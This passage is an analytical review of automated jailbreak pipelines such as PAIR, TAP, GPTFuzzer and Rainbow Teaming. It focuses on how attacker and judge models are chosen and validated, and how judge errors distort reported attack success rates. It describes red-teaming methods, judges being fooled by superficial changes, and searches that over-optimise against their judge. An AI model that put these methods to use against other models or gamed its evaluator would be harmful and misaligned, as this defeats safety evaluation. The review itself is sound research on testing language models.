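The case that attackers needed to be open-weight models is strongest for 2023. Chao and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 as a hosted attacker, and it did worse than both open-weight models. Mehrotra and colleagues worried that the attacker would refuse, and two years later *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* treated refusal as a general problem. Published comparisons may understate the problem, because a team is unlikely to run a full experiment with a model that refuses from the start. None of the four comparisons discussed here uses a Claude model as the attacker, for example, although two include Claude models as targets.

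But several hosted models have also written attacks successfully. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69 of 100 requests. Gemini Pro matched the best open-weight attackers in AutoDAN-Turbo, GPT-4 was Crescendo's original attacker, and Grok 3 Mini got results close to DeepSeek-R1's. GPTFuzzer's use of ChatGPT is weaker evidence, since its mutator doesn't need the harmful question as input.

Open-weight attackers seem to have been more a convenience than a necessity. Vicuna and Mixtral seldom needed special handling, researchers could control their output more easily, and they were good enough for the targets of the time. Some capable hosted models, though not all, would probably have worked in many of the same experiments, perhaps with more wasted calls and more work on the instructions. A provider can also make a hosted model more likely to refuse at any time.

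No one has measured how much an attacker model's refusals reduce its success. The most direct test would run the same model as an attacker with and without its safety training, and count refusals separately from off-topic and badly formatted prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* had both versions of all 22 models, but used only the versions without safety training as attackers.

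## Which models have judged success, and how were they picked?

The original versions of PAIR and TAP used GPT-4 as the judge. Later pipelines have more often used open-weight models, either general chat models or purpose-built classifiers. Some teams picked their judge by testing several candidates against human labels, while others took one from an earlier paper or a benchmark.

The table below covers the five pipelines already described and two from 2026. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that holds conversations of up to eight turns with the target and saves successful tactics for reuse. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs. A coding agent revises and combines them, and the pipeline keeps a new version only if it improves the success rate.

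| Method | In-loop judge | Final judge |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, original default (2023) | GPT-4 (hosted) | GPT-4 (hosted) |
| PAIR, revised version (2024) | Llama Guard (open-weight) | Llama Guard (open-weight) |
| TAP (2023) | GPT-4 (hosted) | GPT-4 (hosted), plus a separate count from human labels |
| GPTFuzzer (2023) | Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (open-weight) | Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (open-weight) |
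| Rainbow Teaming (2024) | Instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B (open-weight family) | GPT-4 (hosted) and Llama Guard (open-weight), reported separately |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) | Gemma-1.1-7B-it (open-weight) | HarmBench's Llama 2 13B classifier (open-weight) and StrongREJECT's automatic grader (model undisclosed) |
| ATTCK-R (2026) | gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) |
| RedDarwin (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Flash, snapshot 0423 (access unclear) | DeepSeek V4 Flash, snapshot 0423 (access unclear) |

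The first row relies on Mehrotra and colleagues, who describe GPT-4 as PAIR's default judge and say that they used PAIR's measure of success.

In six of the eight rows, the same model guides the search and produces the published success rate. Only Rainbow Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo use different models for the two tasks, and Rainbow Teaming does not separate them completely. Its in-loop judge decides which prompts to keep, but Llama Guard's scores help decide which archive cell the pipeline tries to improve next. GPT-4 is therefore its only judge with no influence on the search.

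### What the judges assess

The judges differ in what information they receive and what they assess. When GPT-4 serves as PAIR's judge, its instructions include the original harmful request, and it rates how fully the response answers that request. Llama Guard's instructions in PAIR contain the attack prompt, the response and seven categories of unsafe content, but not the original request. Llama Guard can therefore classify a response as safe or unsafe, but can't check whether it fulfills the original request. This matters because PAIR's attack prompts sometimes drift off topic.

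GPTFuzzer passes only the response to its classifier. Rainbow Teaming's in-loop judge compares two responses and ignores the prompts that produced them. The pipeline repeats the comparison with the order swapped and takes a majority vote, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first. For the published attack success rates, GPT-4 decides whether a response is unsafe in general, while Llama Guard counts it as unsafe only if it violates the risk category assigned to that prompt.

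The 2026 pipelines use graded scales but count only the top grade as a success. The judge in ATTCK-R labels each response as no violation, a violation or a severe violation, and only a severe violation counts. RedDarwin's judge scores responses on a five-point scale, where a success is a 5.

Judges also receive responses of different lengths. PAIR and TAP cut off the target's response at 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, so their judges receive only the opening of a long answer. AutoDAN-Turbo allows up to 4,096 tokens. A judge tested on short openings may have different error rates on full answers, because a model can start to comply and then withhold the important details, or start with a warning and then comply.

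### PAIR's test of six candidates

For the 2024 revision of PAIR, Chao and colleagues collected 100 prompts and responses based on requests from AdvBench. Three expert annotators labelled every pair, with 95% agreement. The team treated the majority label as correct and compared six candidate judges against it.

Two candidates were GPT-4 snapshots, and a response counted as a jailbreak only if they scored it 10 out of 10. A third was the keyword rule from the GCG paper, which looks for common refusal phrases. The other three were trained classifiers: Llama Guard, a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC).

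The paper gives error rates as percentages and reports that about half the pairs were jailbreaks. All of its percentages fit a sample of 43 jailbreaks and 57 other responses, so the counts can be recovered.

| Candidate | Access | Agreement with human majority | False positives, out of 57 | Missed jailbreaks, out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | Hosted | 88% | 9 (16%) | 3 (7%) |
| TDC classifier | Open-weight | 81% | 6 (11%) | 13 (30%) |
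| GCG keyword rule | Published rule | 80% | 13 (23%) | 7 (16%) |
| Llama Guard | Open-weight | 76% | 4 (7%) | 20 (47%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (0125-preview) | Hosted | 74% | 4 (7%) | 22 (51%) |
| BERT classifier | Open-weight | 66% | 2 (4%) | 32 (74%) |

GPT-4-0613 agreed with the annotators most often, but Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard. They wanted few false positives, even if that meant lower success rates, and an open model so that others could reproduce the experiments. They write that Llama Guard had the lowest false positive rate, but BERT's is lower in their table, so false positives alone can't explain the choice. They still had good reason to reject BERT, because it missed about three-quarters of the jailbreaks.

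There is a good argument for making it the priority to avoid false positives in a pipeline like PAIR, because a single one ends the search. After a missed jailbreak, the search continues and may find another. If Llama Guard had an independent 47% chance of missing each jailbreak, it would miss three in a row only about 10% of the time. But its misses are probably concentrated in certain kinds of request, and it could miss every jailbreak of those kinds.

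The test is too small to support fine distinctions. Llama Guard had five fewer false positives than GPT-4-0613, or about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of verdicts are treated as independent. It also missed 17 more jailbreaks, or about 4.6 standard errors. The test therefore gives much stronger evidence that Llama Guard misses more jailbreaks than that it produces fewer false positives. Another team could reasonably have chosen the TDC classifier from the same table, since it was also open and missed seven fewer jailbreaks than Llama Guard, with only two more false positives.

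Reproducibility is a firmer reason for the choice, as the two GPT-4 snapshots show. Given the same instructions, the older one missed 3 jailbreaks and the newer one missed 22. The newer snapshot may have recognised many of those jailbreaks but been less willing to give a 10. Either way, "GPT-4" is not enough to identify a judge. Mehrotra and colleagues give the snapshot when they list GPT-4 as a target, but in their main description of TAP's judge they write only "GPT4".

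### TAP's human labels

Mehrotra and colleagues took their judge, GPT-4, from PAIR and also labelled the results themselves. While labelling, they hid which method had produced each response to avoid favouring their own, and they followed published guidelines for deciding what counts as a jailbreak. They report that the human labels gave qualitatively similar results to GPT-4's.

This check is stronger evidence for TAP's advantage over PAIR than for the exact success rates. If GPT-4 overstated both methods' success rates by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. The labels also can't reveal jailbreaks that the in-loop judge missed during the search, unless the team labelled every response.

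Another reason not to use Llama Guard as TAP's judge was that Mehrotra and colleagues used it as a filter on the target in one set of experiments, replacing any response it classed as unsafe with a refusal. If the same classifier, with the same instructions, had also judged success, the filter would already have removed nearly every response the judge could have counted as a success.

### A classifier trained for one pipeline

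Yu and colleagues trained a judge for GPTFuzzer because they considered human labelling too slow for an automated search, keyword rules too inaccurate, and moderation services and ChatGPT inaccurate, expensive or both. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model that predates ChatGPT, to sort responses into jailbreaks and refusals.

To make the training data, they combined 77 human-written templates with 100 questions, sent all 7,700 prompts to ChatGPT, and labelled every response by hand. They trained the classifier on the responses to 80 of the questions and held out the 1,540 responses to the other 20 to test it against four alternatives.

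| Candidate | Accuracy | False positive rate | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large | 96.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 92.0% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613) | 87.8% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Keyword rule | 71.0% | 8.8% | 65.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 3.3% | 87.3% |

The published rates imply that about 35% of the held-out responses were jailbreaks, so a judge that labelled every response a non-jailbreak would have been about 65% accurate. The moderation service barely improved on that. On the 1,540 responses, RoBERTa made about 59 errors and GPT-4 about 123, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. RoBERTa was also much faster than GPT-4, so on this evidence it was the obvious choice for GPTFuzzer.

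The result may not carry over to other targets, because every response in the test came from ChatGPT. GPTFuzzer also attacked Llama 2, Vicuna, Claude 2 and others, which may refuse in different words or mix compliance and warnings differently. A classifier trained on one model's responses can learn that model's stock phrases instead of how compliance differs from refusal in general.

It may not carry over to new attacks either. Yu and colleagues held out questions but not templates, so responses to all 77 templates appeared in both the training and test data. GPTFuzzer writes new templates, which may draw responses unlike any in the training data. Holding out some templates, or labelling a sample of responses from finished runs, would have been a more relevant test.

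RoBERTa also had an advantage over GPT-4 in this comparison because it was trained on 6,160 labels by the same people who labelled the test set, while GPT-4 received only their written definitions. The test therefore partly measures how well each judge matched this team's habits in borderline cases. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that better instructions might improve GPT-4's accuracy. They also found that RoBERTa's mistakes were usually on responses that people find hard to classify too.

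Even a 2.7% false positive rate can greatly affect which templates the search keeps. In GPTFuzzer's multi-question experiments, the pipeline tries each new template on 100 questions and keeps it if even one response counts as a jailbreak. If false positives were random, a useless template would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.973^100) of being kept. The true figure is probably much lower, since flat refusals are easy to classify. The published success rate is less affected, since a few random errors can't make a template appear to work on most questions.

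GPT-4-0613 was the only candidate judge in both the PAIR and GPTFuzzer tests. It missed about 7% of jailbreaks in both, but its false positive rate was 16% in PAIR's test and 8% in GPTFuzzer's. Some of this difference could be chance, since PAIR's test had only 57 harmless responses. GPTFuzzer's definition of a jailbreak was also broader. A judge's error rates depend on its instructions and on the data, so a team can't assume that rates from another paper will apply to its own tests.

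### How often people agree with each other

Samvelyan and colleagues checked Rainbow Teaming's two final judges on 100 prompts and responses from archives built against two sizes of Llama 2. Four of the paper's authors labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. They did not know how the sample had been put together or what success rates to expect, which was meant to limit bias.

Pairs of human judges agreed on 83% of responses on average. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on 81% and Llama Guard on 78%, while the two models agreed with each other on 79%. Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that both models were reasonable substitutes for human judges.

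These figures look closer than they are, because raters who label most responses unsafe will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this sample, people labelled 70% of responses unsafe on average, GPT-4 labelled 66% and Llama Guard 77%. Two people who each labelled 70% unsafe at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Kappa estimated from these averages is roughly 0.60 between two people, 0.56 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.44 between Llama Guard and people. GPT-4 therefore agrees with people almost as well as people agree with each other, but Llama Guard agrees with them clearly less, even though the annotators used Llama Guard's own categories of harm.

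The 83% agreement among Rainbow Teaming's annotators is also well below the 95% among PAIR's. Chao and colleagues may have calculated theirs differently, for example by comparing each annotator with the majority. Their task may also have been easier, because PAIR's annotators could check each response against a specific request, while Rainbow Teaming's had to decide whether a response was unsafe in general. When people disagree on 17% of responses, a judge has no single correct success rate to reproduce.

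This check did not cover Llama 2 70B, the in-loop judge in Rainbow Teaming. The paper defends its use of comparisons by citing earlier research, which found that language models agree with people more often when comparing two responses than when grading one. It doesn't give a reason for choosing Llama 2 70B.

### Judges taken from benchmarks

AutoDAN-Turbo's final judges come from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The HarmBench judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model that checks whether a response is both harmful and relevant to the request. The StrongREJECT grader also considers the quality of the response. Liu and colleagues chose these judges to make the evaluation fair and standardised, and rely on the benchmarks for evidence that the judges are accurate.

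AutoDAN-Turbo uses Gemma-1.1-7B-it as its in-loop judge throughout, which the team says was for consistency. Using the same judge makes attackers easier to compare but doesn't make the judge accurate. Its scores determine both when to stop and which strategies enter the library, because AutoDAN-Turbo defines a strategy as a change that raises the score. If Gemma consistently overrates some kind of response, the library will fill up with strategies for producing it.

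In some runs, Gemma was the attacker, summariser, target and in-loop judge, which makes the separate HarmBench classifier especially valuable.

### The judges of 2026

Rahman and colleagues chose ATTCK-R's judge with a test much like PAIR's. They randomly sampled 300 conversations from eight attacker-target pairings and discarded 21 with broken formatting. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled the rest, with a kappa of 0.73 for their agreement on whether a conversation contained any violation.

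The three candidates were gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B. Rahman and colleagues compared them by *F1 score*, which combines false positives and misses in one number:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + misses)

The open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen3-8B 62%. People found violations in 122 of the 279 conversations, so a judge that labelled every conversation a violation would have scored 61% on the same measure. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B did little better than that.

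The winner, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless conversations (9.6%) and missed 18 of 122 violations (14.8%). Its kappa with the human labels works out at about 0.76, slightly higher than the two students' kappa with each other. This is good evidence that gpt-oss-20b can detect violations in ATTCK-R's conversations, and more relevant than GPTFuzzer's test because the sample came from several attackers and targets.

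The published success rate, ATTCK-R, however, counts only severe violations, while the F1 scores treat mild and severe violations as the same. Rahman and colleagues combined the two categories because the boundary is subjective and even experts disagree about it. That is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it leaves the distinction between mild and severe violations, which the success rate depends on, largely untested.

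The paper also tries to correct the success rate for the judge's errors. It rounds the error rates up to 12% and 15% and calculates the true rate as (0.706 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.15). It gives the result as about 0.70, but the formula equals about 0.80. Neither figure is a good estimate of the true rate, because the error rates are for any violation and the 0.706 is for severe ones.

Ma and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash as RedDarwin's common judge. Its verdicts determined which attacks were kept during the search, and it also judged the finished attacks on new requests and targets. The team compared its verdicts with human labels on a sample of responses and described the agreement as strong.

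The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also one of the four targets during the search, so it graded some of its own responses. This could have made it more lenient or more severe on them, and the success rates can't show which. Checking this would require comparing its errors on its own responses with its errors on other targets' responses.

### Have judges moved towards open weights?

Pipelines in the table appear to move away from hosted judges after 2023. PAIR replaced GPT-4 with Llama Guard, AutoDAN-Turbo used an open-weight in-loop judge and classifier, and ATTCK-R used gpt-oss-20b for everything. But GPTFuzzer had already published its own classifier in 2023, and Rainbow Teaming still used GPT-4 for its main results in 2024. X-Teaming, a 2025 pipeline that Rahman and colleagues compare with ATTCK-R, used the hosted GPT-4o as its in-loop judge.

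The evidence from 2026 is too thin to establish a trend. Only one of the two pipelines in the table clearly uses an open-weight judge. DeepSeek has released the weights of earlier models, including DeepSeek-R1, but RedDarwin doesn't specify in its set-up description whether the snapshot it used can be downloaded.

Choosing an open-weight judge seems to sacrifice less accuracy than it once did. In PAIR's test, Llama Guard agreed with people 12 percentage points less often than GPT-4-0613 did, but Chao and colleagues accepted this, partly for reproducibility. In ATTCK-R's test, Rahman and colleagues found that the open-weight gpt-oss-20b was the most accurate candidate. Their only hosted candidate was GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model from 2024, so a stronger hosted model might have been more accurate.

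## How much does the judge change the search and the reported success rate?

If a judge only scores the final outputs, its mistakes affect only the reported success rate. When a judge also guides the search, its mistakes change which prompts the pipeline keeps and when it stops, so a poor judge can leave few real jailbreaks to count.

### From error rates to a success rate

Suppose a judge classifies a fixed set of responses. It correctly flags some of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flags some of the harmless responses, so the rate it reports is:

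observed rate = (true positive rate × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate))

The true positive rate is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. In the validation test by Chao and colleagues, these were 93% and 16% for GPT-4-0613, and 53% and 7% for Llama Guard. The formula then gives:

| True rate | GPT-4-0613 would report | Llama Guard would report |
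|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.7% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 30.0% |
| 90% | 85.3% | 48.4% |

With these error rates, GPT-4 overstates any true rate below about 70%, while Llama Guard overstates only those below about 13%. If 10 of 100 responses were real jailbreaks, Llama Guard would correctly flag about five of them and wrongly flag about six other responses. Its 11.6% is close to the true rate only because the missed jailbreaks and the false flags nearly cancel out.

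Errors of this kind also shrink the measured differences between methods. If one attack's true success rate is 20 points higher than another's, the measured gap would be about 15 points with GPT-4 as the judge and about 9 with Llama Guard.

The formula assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every target, attack and topic, but PAIR's results show that they aren't. With Llama Guard's measured error rates, the formula can only give results between 7% and 53%, yet PAIR reports 88% against Vicuna and 0% against Claude 2.1. The 88% is explained by PAIR's repeated tries, and the 0% probably reflects outright refusals. The formula can estimate how a judge would score a batch of responses like those in its validation test, but it can't convert a published success rate into a true one.

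The "true rate" also needs a definition. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the success criteria it stands in for, which researchers usually can't apply directly to every response. Criteria can be precise without being good. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge could perfectly apply a rule that counts any response containing "hibiscus" as undesirable without measuring safety at all.

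### Different judges, same responses

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four open-weight judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, each labelled by three people. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the others were small chat models given a short instruction to answer yes or no. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that people also called jailbreaks, and *recall* is the true positive rate. The published figures imply that people labelled 270 responses (45%) as jailbreaks, which makes it possible to calculate the success rate each judge would have reported.

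| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same responses could therefore yield a published success rate of 3% or 53%. The classifier's rate is too high because it flags about 16% of harmless responses as jailbreaks, while the chat models miss many real jailbreaks and so report rates that are too low.

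These results may not be typical of chat models. None of the three models has more than 7 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune the instructions given to them. Gao acknowledges that the wording may explain part of the low recall. The larger gpt-oss-20b caught 85% of violations in ATTCK-R's validation test.

Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision to remove false positives. This works only if the precision was measured on similar data, because precision falls when real jailbreaks are rare. At a true rate of 10%, the HarmBench classifier's error rates would give a reported rate of about 24%. Multiplying that by a precision of 0.835 lowers it only to 20%, still double the true rate. The correction also doesn't account for jailbreaks the judge misses. Gao therefore recommends measuring precision and recall on a human-labelled sample from the same experiment.

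Judges can also be misled. Gao found that superficial changes to a response can alter a verdict even when the harmful content remains.

Two judges also gave very different results for prompts written with Rainbow Teaming. Samvelyan and colleagues used the method to write 1,000 prompts covering the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. At least one prompt worked for 7 of the requests according to the benchmark's own classifier, and for 41 according to Llama Guard. Without human labels, we can't tell which count is closer to the truth.

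The judge can also change how well a defence seems to work. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran Rainbow Teaming against Llama 2 7B with and without a *system prompt* (a standing instruction to the model) that stressed safety. The system prompt reduced the success rate from 92% to 51% according to GPT-4, but only from 95% to 74% according to Llama Guard. The gap between the two judges therefore grew from 3 to 23 percentage points. The formula would predict this if Llama Guard had the higher false positive rate here, because a more resistant target gives more harmless responses for the judge to misclassify.

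TAP's human labels show that a judge's errors can also differ between two attacks. The table compares GPT-4's verdicts with those of Mehrotra and colleagues.

| Target | Method | Success rate by GPT-4 | Success rate by human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | TAP | 84% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | PAIR | 44% | 58% |
| Average of nine targets | TAP | 78% | 66% |
| Average of nine targets | PAIR | 58% | 53% |

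TAP leads whether GPT-4 or people judge success, but its lead against GPT-4 Turbo falls from 40 points under GPT-4's judgments to 18 under people's. If GPT-4 had the same error rates on both methods, its judgments would show a smaller gap than people's. It must therefore have erred differently on the two methods, even though both used the same attacker, in-loop judge and requests.

### A stable judge is not necessarily an accurate one

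A judge might also give different verdicts when a team repeats an experiment. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) presented an attack that replaces words in a request with synonyms, and tested it on 159 HarmBench requests. They ran their experiments with three random seeds and compared the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4-0613 as judges on five conditions against Llama 2 7B.

In this comparison, success rates under the classifier did not change between seeds. Under GPT-4, their standard deviation was at most 1.8 percentage points, or about three verdicts out of 159. Mura and colleagues cite this stability as a reason to prefer the classifier, along with reproducibility and earlier evidence that GPT-4 is prone to false positives.

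For one of the competing attacks, the classifier reported a success rate of 57.9% and GPT-4 reported 45.1%, a gap much larger than GPT-4's variation between runs. GPT-4 gave the lower rate, which doesn't fit the idea that it flags too much. In the other four conditions, the two judges were within 1.3 points of each other. Mura and colleagues did not compare these verdicts with human labels, so the experiment shows that the classifier is consistent but not that it is right.

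### Changing TAP's in-loop judge

Mehrotra and colleagues tested how the in-loop judge affects TAP's search. They kept Vicuna as the attacker and replaced GPT-4 as the in-loop judge with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama Guard or a rule that looks for common refusal phrases. GPT-4 remained the final judge in every run, so the table shows how many jailbreaks GPT-4 accepted for each in-loop judge.

| In-loop judge | Off-topic check | Success against GPT-4 Turbo | Average target queries | Success against Vicuna |
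|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 84% | 22.5 | 98% |
| Llama Guard | No | 26% | 78.7 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 4.2% | 4.4 | 14% |
| Refusal-phrase rule | No | 4% | 5.6 | 24% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo failed as a judge because it kept marking attacks as successful when the target had not complied, and TAP stops at the first attack marked successful. The average search ended after 4.4 queries, barely more than the four prompts TAP can send in its first round. If GPT-3.5 had also been the final judge, TAP would presumably have appeared to succeed on almost every request in fewer than five queries.

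In TAP, an average of 4.4 queries means that GPT-3.5 flagged at least one response in five, and GPT-4 rejected nearly all of these. GPT-3.5's error rate seems to have been much higher than in GPTFuzzer's validation test, where a snapshot of the model wrongly flagged only 12% of harmless responses. The judge's instructions and the responses it judged differed between the two. A team that relied on GPTFuzzer's test would have expected TAP's search to work far better with this judge.

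Llama Guard's low success rate has several possible causes, because replacing GPT-4 changed more than the quality of the verdicts:

- Llama Guard did not perform the off-topic check. However, TAP with GPT-4 and no off-topic check still succeeded on 72% of requests, so this explains at most 12 points of the 58-point drop if the changes acted independently.
- Llama Guard gives a verdict of safe or unsafe, while GPT-4 gives a score from 1 to 10 that TAP uses to rank prompts. This probably mattered little, since TAP succeeded on 86% of requests when GPT-4 gave only binary scores. But Mehrotra and colleagues did not test binary scores and no off-topic check together.
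- Llama Guard received only the target's response, with an empty prompt in place of the attack. It could not tell whether the response answered the original request, so it could stop the search at unsafe content on another subject.
- Llama Guard may have missed real jailbreaks. Its searches used more queries on average than those with GPT-4 and no off-topic check (78.7 and 55.4), which fits this explanation.

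The last two causes probably account for most of the drop, but the experiment can't separate them. Mehrotra and colleagues still found Llama Guard promising for such a small model and suggested that a few small judges, each specialised in certain harms, might match GPT-4.

GPT-4 had an advantage in this comparison because it was also the final judge. It would accept most of the jailbreaks it had already approved, and might reject some real ones that another judge had found. This can't explain most of its lead, because the GPT-4-guided search had a 76% success rate by human labels. The paper gives no human labels for the other three.

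Vicuna, an open-weight model, was the attacker in all four runs. TAP's success rate was 84% with a hosted judge and 26% with Llama Guard, which made both the attacker and the judge open-weight. Modern open-weight judges might do much better, but this experiment suggests that TAP's results depended on the judge as well as on Vicuna.

### When the search learns to please the judge

A search can come to favour prompts that the judge scores too highly, even if no one intends to exploit the judge. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking.

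Samvelyan and colleagues tested two judges in Rainbow Teaming, with Llama 2 7B as the target. In the standard version, a Llama 2 70B judge compared the target's response to a new prompt with its response to the archived prompt. The alternative version used Llama Guard's estimated probability that a response was unsafe, and replaced the archived prompt whenever the new one scored higher.

Using Llama Guard's score to steer the search raised the success rate measured by Llama Guard but lowered the rate measured by GPT-4. If the search had found more harmful responses, both rates should have risen. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that the search overfitted to Llama Guard, and they also found that it produced lower-quality prompts. A team that used Llama Guard both to steer the search and to judge the final results would have seen only the higher rate.

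The alternative version also made few changes to the archive once its prompts neared Llama Guard's maximum score, while the version with the comparison judge kept updating it even after every cell held a successful prompt.

The experiment replaced a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter classifier and also replaced comparisons with scores, so it doesn't show whether comparing responses is safer than scoring them. Having the same Llama 2 70B model give scores would have tested that better. The experiment is still good evidence that a rising score from the in-loop judge doesn't always mean that the attacks are getting better.

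Human labels show the same risk in Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity experiments. The pipeline used a judging procedure from the CyberSecEval benchmark both to guide the search and to report the result. The judge scored the attacks as 100% successful against all four targets, while human experts put the rates at 94%, 92%, 80% and 80%. Most of the attacks worked, but the judge counted up to 20 failures in an archive of 100 prompts as successes, and its scores did not show the differences between targets.

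*A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they progressed and found no clear rise in how harmful people rated the responses. However, people labelled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged, so an attack could have produced a greater number of harmful responses over time without making the average flagged response more harmful. The finding therefore doesn't establish that the attacks were only getting better at getting responses flagged.

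The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flagged responses are real jailbreaks and the errors are independent, three flagged responses would include at least one real jailbreak 87.5% of the time. But a judge is likely to repeat the same mistake on similar responses, so the gain would be smaller.

### Judging by reconstructing the request

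Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, propose replacing the judge's single verdict with a series of narrower tasks. Their method works with any general-purpose model and needs no extra training:

1. A model receives only the target's response and writes the request that the response seems to answer. It ignores anything the response merely repeats or refuses to provide. If nothing is left, the response is not a jailbreak.
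2. The model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. For each decoy, the model receives the original request, the reconstructed request and the decoy, and decides which of the last two matches the original. It can also answer that neither does.
4. The response counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

Davis and colleagues tested the method on PAIR and four other attacks. For PAIR, they targeted Qwen2-7B and used three different models as the judge. Each model both guided the search in its own run and judged the final result, so the differences between columns combine the effects of both roles.

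| Judging method | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct yes-or-no question | 8% | 68% | 84% |
| StrongREJECT's scoring rubric | 92% | 26% | 88% |
| Reconstruction | 86% | 64% | 82% |

Changing the judge model moved PAIR's success rate by 76 points with the direct question and by 22 points with reconstruction. The judge's instructions mattered as much as the model. For the run guided by Qwen, the same model's judgments gave a success rate of 8% with a direct question and 92% with the rubric. Interpreting a success rate therefore requires knowing the judge's instructions as well as its model.

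The paper gives no human labels for these PAIR responses, so consistency between models doesn't prove that the new method is accurate. Davis and colleagues compared the method with human labels on two other benchmarks. On HarmBench, its average error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the direct question. Its F1 score ranged from 0.54 to 0.79, depending on the model.

HarmBench's classifier had an F1 score of 0.90 in Gao's test, on what appears to be the same data that Davis and colleagues used. They left such classifiers out of their comparison because, they say, developers had trained them on those labelled responses. Gao describes the data as a validation set, which would normally mean that the classifier wasn't trained on it. If Gao is right, the specialised classifier is the more accurate judge on HarmBench, although the reconstruction method might cope better with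 unfamiliar data.

The new method makes very few false positives on refusals, but it misses many real jailbreaks. Some harmful answers are too incomplete or too general for a model to work out what the request was. The paper expresses this as a pair of limits on the true success rate:

(r − β) / (1 − β) ≤ true rate ≤ r / (1 − α)

Here, r is the share of responses from which the model reconstructs the right request. α is the share of real jailbreaks from which it fails to reconstruct the request, and β is the share of other responses from which it does reconstruct it. Measured α averaged about 0.40 for full answers to harmful requests, and β was close to zero for refusals. If r were 50%, the true jailbreak rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 83%. The method is therefore better at ruling out false successes than at estimating how often an attack works.

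It also needs at least seven model calls, instead of one, to judge a response that isn't a refusal. Davis and colleagues tested it only with judges of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and warn that a search might learn to exploit it too.

### Can judges that agree with people be trusted?

In Rainbow Teaming's validation test, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human majority on 90% of the responses in Gao's study. These results are good evidence that automatic judging can be reliable, and they suggest that the worst results from small, untuned chat models are avoidable.

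*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results for some of the same judges. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and up to 58% of the time on Gemma 27B's.

The difference probably comes largely from how the researchers chose the responses. An ordinary validation set includes many easy cases, such as flat refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only responses that another automatic judge, a StrongREJECT classifier, had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the easy cases and left many responses that a model would label harmful but a person would not. A judge can be 90% accurate on a normal mix of responses and still do little better than chance on this set.

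The harder test is not a fair measure of a judge's general accuracy, but it more closely resembles the final judge's task after a search, when an in-loop judge has already marked the responses as successful. High agreement on a general sample is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline's reported successes are real.

Probably only about 22% of the flagged responses in the study were harmful and the rest were false positives, but the paper's figures conflict. It counts 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but swaps their shares, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm.

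Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem. For some requests in the study, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong, so a majority vote would have repeated their mistakes.

A more direct check is to have people label a random sample of the successes that a finished search reports. If a pipeline reports 90% success and people confirm 80 of 100 sampled successes, the corrected rate is 72%, with a sampling error of about 8 points either way on the 80%. This correction doesn't assume that error rates carry over from another dataset, because people label the pipeline's own results. It can't recover jailbreaks that the in-loop judge missed, though, so 72% estimates only what the search found, and the attacker could have achieved more with a better judge.

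## What did the choices cost in money and time?

A team that uses hosted services pays for every token (a word or part of a word) that a model reads or writes. For each role, the charge is:

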